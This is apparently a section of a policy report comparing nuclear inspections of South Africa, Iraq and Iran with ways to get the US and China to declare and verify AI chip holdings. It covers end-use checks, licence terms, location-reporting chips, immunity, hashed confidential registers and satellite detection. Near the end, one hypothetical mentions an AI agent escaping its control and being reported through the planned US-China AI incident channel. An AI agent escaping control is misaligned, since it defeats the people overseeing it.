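Iran is the clearest case of a state cutting inspectors' access because of sanctions. In 2015 it agreed to limit its nuclear work and accept extra monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. Under the deal, the IAEA could monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) as well as the uranium itself. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the extra monitoring unless relief from oil and banking sanctions arrived within about two months.

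The law took effect in February 2021. At first Iran left the cameras running but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The sanctions stayed in place, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras. By 2023 the IAEA was reporting that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made.

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of what exists and where it has been. Inspectors can rely on an earlier count of a stock as long as seals and cameras show that nobody has added or removed anything. If the record breaks, a recount covers only what inspectors are shown. A hypothetical workshop that can make up to 200 rotors (the spinning part of a centrifuge) a month could make as many as 4,000 during 20 months without monitoring. If Iran then presented 2,500, inspectors could count them,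 but they couldn't rule out another 1,500 somewhere else.

The IAEA continued to inspect Iran's enrichment plants almost daily until June 2025, so it still knew how much uranium Iran had. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to a text of the IAEA's November 2026 report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but UN sanctions on Iran came back into force that month. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium.

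A second war began in February 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that by November inspectors could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, or 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The only nuclear site they had recently visited was the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, though this does not show that Iran has diverted any.

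Inspectors have never established a baseline for one Iranian enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

Sanctions explain the gap in the centrifuge record much better than they explain the missing uranium. The law of December 2020 made access depend on sanctions relief, but inspectors lost track of the uranium when the bombing started. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. According to a later report in Asharq Al-Awsat, a deputy foreign minister said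 in November 2026 that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | South Africa | Iraq | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did sanctions relief depend on nuclear compliance? | No | Yes, but US officials undermined the promise | Yes, until the United States withdrew it in 2018 |
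| Did records survive? | Plant records, yes; most weapons papers, no | Many, though Iraq hid them until 1995 | Gaps since 2021 for centrifuges and 2025 for uranium |
| Did the government want to look compliant? | Yes | Not at first; yes by 2002 | Only on certain conditions |
| Time until the IAEA accepted the account of past work | About 2 years for highly enriched uranium | About 6 years | Not yet |

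South Africa disclosed its programme without a promise of relief, so such a promise isn't always necessary. Governments that did expect relief tended to cooperate only while it was at stake. This was also true of Libya, which gave up a small nuclear programme in 2003. Kelley says it granted almost every request for access until the United States and Britain declared themselves satisfied. Once sanctions ended and oil sales resumed, Libya saw little reason to stay open. Proposals to reward honest declarations of AI chips would therefore have to keep some of the reward in reserve.

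Surviving records best explain how quickly inspectors could rebuild a baseline. A wish to look compliant helped in South Africa, where officials opened every site the team asked to see, but it didn't help in Iraq in 2002. These influences can't be separated cleanly because the countries' circumstances also differed. South Africa was changing its system of government, Iraq had lost a war and Iran was under attack.

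China's position on AI chips is closest to Iran's before 2025. China could withhold information in response to US controls, and no foreign army could force it to accept inspectors. But the United States has never promised to lift its chip controls in return for a declaration, so China, unlike Iran, has no such broken promise to resent.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Uranium leaves microscopic radioactive traces in buildings, whereas a chip leaves nothing behind when someone moves it. But Kelley says swabs for such traces played almost no part in South Africa and added little in Iraq, where contaminated samples led to false accusations. Sampling Iraqi rivers was more useful because it showed that Iraq was not secretly producing plutonium. The nearest equivalent for chips is the Blackwell fingerprint in published AI models, which can reveal the type of chip used but not how many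 there were or where they are now.

A bigger difference is that inspectors in South Africa could rely on conservation of mass. All the U-235 had to be in the product, the waste or the losses, and almost all of it was in one country. There is no such balance for chips within a country that imports them. Inspectors could start with the world's total production and subtract every chip they had found elsewhere, but even small percentage errors would be large relative to the result. If the world has about 20 million H100e, an error of 3 per cent is 600,000, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

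De Klerk could order a full accounting because two state organisations held all the weapons material. Private companies, universities and dealers hold most of China's AI chips, and the government may not know who has the smuggled ones, so it could submit an incomplete declaration in good faith. Finding undeclared chips would also be less revealing, because chips are traded commercially. A few hundred in a warehouse could be a dealer's stock, whereas weapons-grade uranium in an unlisted building is alarming in itself.

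Chip declarations would also need to be checked faster than nuclear ones. Uranium enriched in 1980 is still usable in a bomb, so it was worth spending 19 years on South Africa's accounts. Inspectors needed two years for the country's highly enriched uranium, and even that would be slow for chips, which lose much of their importance in that time if production keeps growing. The draft AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for the first inventory.

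South Africa's arrangement to protect its suppliers would also be difficult to copy. Inspectors there could measure uranium without asking who had sold the equipment that enriched it. But the serial numbers that identify chips would also help investigators trace the smugglers. If China left them out of its register, it would protect its suppliers, but inspectors would find it harder to tell whether they were counting the same chips at two sites.

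## Export controls that increase disclosure, and ways to make declarations safe

### End-use checks in China

Some US export controls have led Chinese organisations to disclose more. The clearest case is the Unverified List, where BIS puts foreign companies when it can't confirm that US goods went where the buyer said. A company on this list can still buy US goods, but its suppliers can't use licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from the company about how it will use the goods. BIS usually confirms a purchase with an end-use check, which in China requires the commerce ministry's help. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" these checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for them.

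In October 2022 BIS attached consequences to such delays. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes two deadlines. If a company did not complete a check within 60 days of the request, BIS would add it to the Unverified List. If the host government then prevented the check for another 60 days, BIS would begin the process of moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period started immediately, so China had until early December to allow their checks.

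BIS says that it had faced long delays in scheduling checks in China and that the new policy led directly to visits, according to WTTL's *BIS Clears Verification Backlog Credits Policy Change*. The table shows the main changes to the Unverified List.

| Date | Chinese organisations added | Chinese organisations removed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 33 | |
| October 2022 | 31 | 9 |
| December 2022 | | 25 or 26 |
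| August 2023 | | 27 |
| December 2023 | 13 | 4 |

The additions for 2022 come from China Daily's *27 Chinese entities off US list biz to grow* (2023). For December 2022, BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) reports 25 removals, while WTTL reports 26. The nine removals in October came on the day BIS announced the policy, so the policy can't have caused them. Excluding those nine, BIS cleared at least 56 Chinese organisations in the following 14 months.

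BIS had an interest in presenting its policy as a success, but China's commerce ministry also welcomed the August 2023 removals from the Unverified List. It called them "conducive to the normal trade" between the two countries' companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

Cooperation remained incomplete. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023) reports that BIS had seen better cooperation from China. Four days after removing those companies, however, BIS added 13 Chinese organisations it could not verify, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023). It is unclear whether the checks continued at the same rate until 2026.

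The policy worked because it made disclosure lower the risk of new controls, where disclosure usually raises it. The owner of a supercomputer gains by publishing if B > Δp × L, where B is the benefit of publishing, Δp is the rise in the probability of new controls and L is the loss they would cause. For a company facing an end-use check, Δp is negative, so the company gains by admitting the officials even if B is zero. To use invented numbers, suppose a listing would cost the company $50 million, and the chance of one is 5 per cent if it admits the officials and 80 per cent if it doesn't. Admitting them then saves an expected 0.75 × $50 million, or $37.5 million.

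The 2022 policy also changed the ministry's incentives. A cautious ministry might keep one centre's machine off the TOP500 to protect other centres, but under this policy the ministry's refusal put dozens of Chinese companies at risk.

It would be harder to get the same result from a supercomputing centre. An end-use check concerns particular shipments, and most of the companies BIS cleared presumably had nothing to hide. BIS put the National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it believed the university's machines were for military work, and an honest account of that work would only confirm BIS's reason for the listing. A company with smuggled H100s would also fail an honest check.

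Companies also had limited reason to believe that cooperating with checks would protect them from listing, because a company could pass a check and still be added to the Entity List for another reason. On the day of the December 2022 removals, BIS added 36 mostly Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the memory chip maker YMTC, which had been on the Unverified List since October. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022), BIS acted in concert with its new policy on checks, but its stated reasons included military modernisation and the risk of diversion.

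### Licence conditions

An export licence can make disclosure a condition of purchase. The 2026 terms for Nvidia's H200 require the chips to be tested in a US laboratory and the buyer to have compliance procedures, so every legal shipment leaves a record of who bought the chips and how many. But these records exist only if someone buys chips under the licence. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

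The remote-access rule of November 2026 relies more on the principle behind the end-use checks. An exporter must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre won't supply this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that withholds it may therefore lose its supply of chips.

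BIS set the rule's threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Reports in TPP would convert easily into H100e.

The rule's exception for US companies in Malaysia and four other countries requires shipments to be reported. Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must report. Either way, BIS will receive data on a part of the market that outsiders have had to estimate. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has also said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

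Disclosure through licensing has large gaps. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so ByteDance could rent chips for that work without creating a licence record. BIS also doesn't have to share what it learns with China or the public. The data could help the United States check a Chinese declaration but would not help China check an American one.

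### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress had not passed the Act by the end of November.

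The bill allows the Commerce Department to rely on inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. The signals would be the hardest to evade, and CSET found them to be the cheapest too, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

A fast reply can rule out a distant location. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. This is because light travels only 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, and the signal has to go both ways. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since a congested network in Malaysia could cause the same delay as a move to China.

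The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can report which country a chip is in. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that by 1 December Nvidia had said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool so that BIS could audit their chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a small fraction of the world's total.

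Inspections under the bill might be easy to cheat. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits but not random or short-notice ones, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this kind of evasion.

China objects to location reporting as a security risk. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The Chip Security Act would only require a way to locate chips, but Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. Chinese officials could reasonably see that requirement as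 a way for Washington to switch off their computers.

Location reporting would do little to improve the baseline count of existing chips. The committee's version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips exported or transferred from then on. Buyers of smuggled chips in China could block older chips from responding to location signals. An agreement could use the same technology for chips made later if both governments trusted the servers that sent the signals.

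### Immunity for chips declared by a deadline

Because a declaration of smuggled chips would give prosecutors evidence against the owner's suppliers, an agreement might have to include immunity. The United States would promise not to use the declaration in criminal cases or as grounds for an Entity List designation. After a deadline, the full penalty would apply to any undeclared chip. This proposal is an inference from the success of end-use checks and has no prominent advocate.

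US law already has a limited form of protection called use immunity. Prosecutors may not use a witness's compelled testimony, or evidence it leads them to, but they may still prosecute using independent evidence. Use immunity for chip declarations would let the Supermicro prosecution continue with the evidence it already has. Singapore has brought its own charges over diverted chips, so it and other transit countries would have to offer the same protection.

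If immunity brought half of the smuggled chips into the declaration, the share of China's total missing from the baseline would fall from about 35 to 18 per cent. This calculation uses Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips and 1.2 million H100e for other chips. China's government might also learn how many smuggled chips its own companies have.

Immunity would reward smuggling, and brokers who expect it could smuggle more. Suppose a broker can make $10 million on a shipment but has a 25 per cent chance of being caught and losing $60 million. His expected loss is $15 million, so he refuses. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an amnesty will come before investigators catch him, his expected loss falls to $7.5 million and he takes the job.

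Negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting the immunity to chips made before a date that had already passed when they announced it. Someone could still smuggle an older chip into China before the deadline, and its date of manufacture would not reveal that. Negotiators could also charge owners a fee, perhaps the 25 per cent that the United States levies on licensed H200s, to reduce the disadvantage to companies that obeyed the rules.

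Neither measure fully answers the objection, and immunity would seriously weaken US enforcement if smuggling continued. Immunity therefore makes sense only as part of an agreement that tracks new chips. The smuggling routes it covered would then be of little further use, and the United States would get a better count of chips by giving up convictions it might never have obtained.

### Removal from the Entity List

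BIS could also remove a supercomputing centre from the Entity List, or ease its licence terms, once inspectors had confirmed its declaration. This too is an inference from the Unverified List, where BIS described removal as a "concrete benefit" of cooperation. The centre would regain access to US parts and software, and suppliers would face less risk in selling to it.

The United States would be supplying organisations it believes work on weapons. A centre might declare that it owned 20,000 chips and keep using them for the same work. The Defense or Energy Department could also block a deal that diplomats had negotiated, because removal from the Entity List needs a unanimous vote.

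A narrower offer would be easier to defend. BIS could keep the centre on the list but review licence applications for civilian parts case by case, as it did for the Guangzhou centre in 2015. It could ease the terms in stages, so the centre would still have something to lose if it stopped cooperating. But China would have reason to doubt the promise, because the United States undermined its earlier offers of relief to Iraq and Iran.

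The offer will also lose value as Chinese suppliers improve. The Shenzhen centre built the fastest machine on the TOP500 while on the Entity List, so it might not reveal its foundry in exchange for access to Intel processors. Centres and companies that still depend on foreign chips would have more reason to accept.

### Confidential declarations

A party could submit its declaration to an international body instead of its rival. The body would check the register and tell other governments only the total and whether inspections had confirmed it. South Africa's arrangement with the IAEA, which kept inspectors from investigating its suppliers, is a partial precedent, but applying it to chips is an inference.

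China would have to trust the body not to leak, and Iran's accusation that its enemies exploit nuclear inspections shows how easily that trust fails. Cryptography could reduce the trust required. A party would combine each entry in its register with a random number and pass the result through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It would deposit the resulting codes and keep the entries secret.

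If inspectors found 5,000 unfamiliar H100s two years later, the party could reveal the relevant entry. Anyone could recalculate the code and check that it matched one from the original deposit. The chips would then be part of the baseline, so nobody would have to decide whether they belonged to a new secret project.

A dishonest party could deposit codes for invented sites and later use them to explain new chips. Random checks would make that risky. If 25 of 500 entries were false and inspectors opened 50 at random, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. But checking listed sites can't reveal omitted ones, and each entry the inspectors open exposes some of what the party wanted to hide. The other side would also have no reliable total until inspectors had opened many entries.

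### Reports from US cloud companies

China is unlikely to disclose its AI chip holdings if American companies can keep theirs secret. The US government could require cloud companies to report how many AI chips they have at each site and how much computing power they rent to foreign customers, then share agreed totals with China. The Biden administration's 2024 proposal that cloud companies identify foreign customers and the shipment reports in the remote-access rule are steps in this direction, but their purpose is to enforce US controls, and the idea of sharing the results with China is this report's inference.

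Reports on customers would also help count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which have the widest absolute range in ChinaTalk's estimate. Companies would worry less about competitors and attackers if they could report ranges or regional totals, but those figures would be harder to verify.

The political obstacle is greater. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president could more easily accept domestic reporting than inspections, but without inspections China would have to take the US government's word.

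### Detection without cooperation

Checking declarations would reduce what a declarer could gain by lying. Unlike most of the other repairs, this one has named advocates, including Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues. Inspectors could use Nvidia's sales records to identify the first buyer of each batch of chips, then ask that buyer where the chips are now. This is slow when the buyer was a front company, and it doesn't help with Chinese chips, because their production records are in China.

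Power use can reveal large sites that the sales records miss. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, and satellite images could show its substations and cooling equipment. A site with 100 chips would draw about 140 kilowatts, no more than a large shop. Blackwell chips need less power for the same computing capacity, and chips in storage use none.

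These methods intrude little on the declaring party, because they can work without inspectors entering a building. China might still regard them as espionage. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed that problem in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal what the satellites were meant to observe. A similar promise for data centres would make hiding a large cluster riskier. Small clusters would remain the main gap in detection, so detection can support the incentives to declare but can't replace them.

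### The US–China AI dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, though not about counting chips. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session of a formal dialogue in September 2026, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Both governments then announced they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

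On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, named three likely topics: how to classify risks, which incidents to report, and how to involve other countries. Neither agenda includes chip inventories or export controls.

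Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session, but it is unclear whether the session took place.

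The planned US-China AI incident channel could show, on a small scale, whether either government will volunteer damaging information. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. A Chinese developer reporting that an AI agent had escaped its control might have to explain what hardware the agent was running on. A chip inventory would require far more disclosure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.
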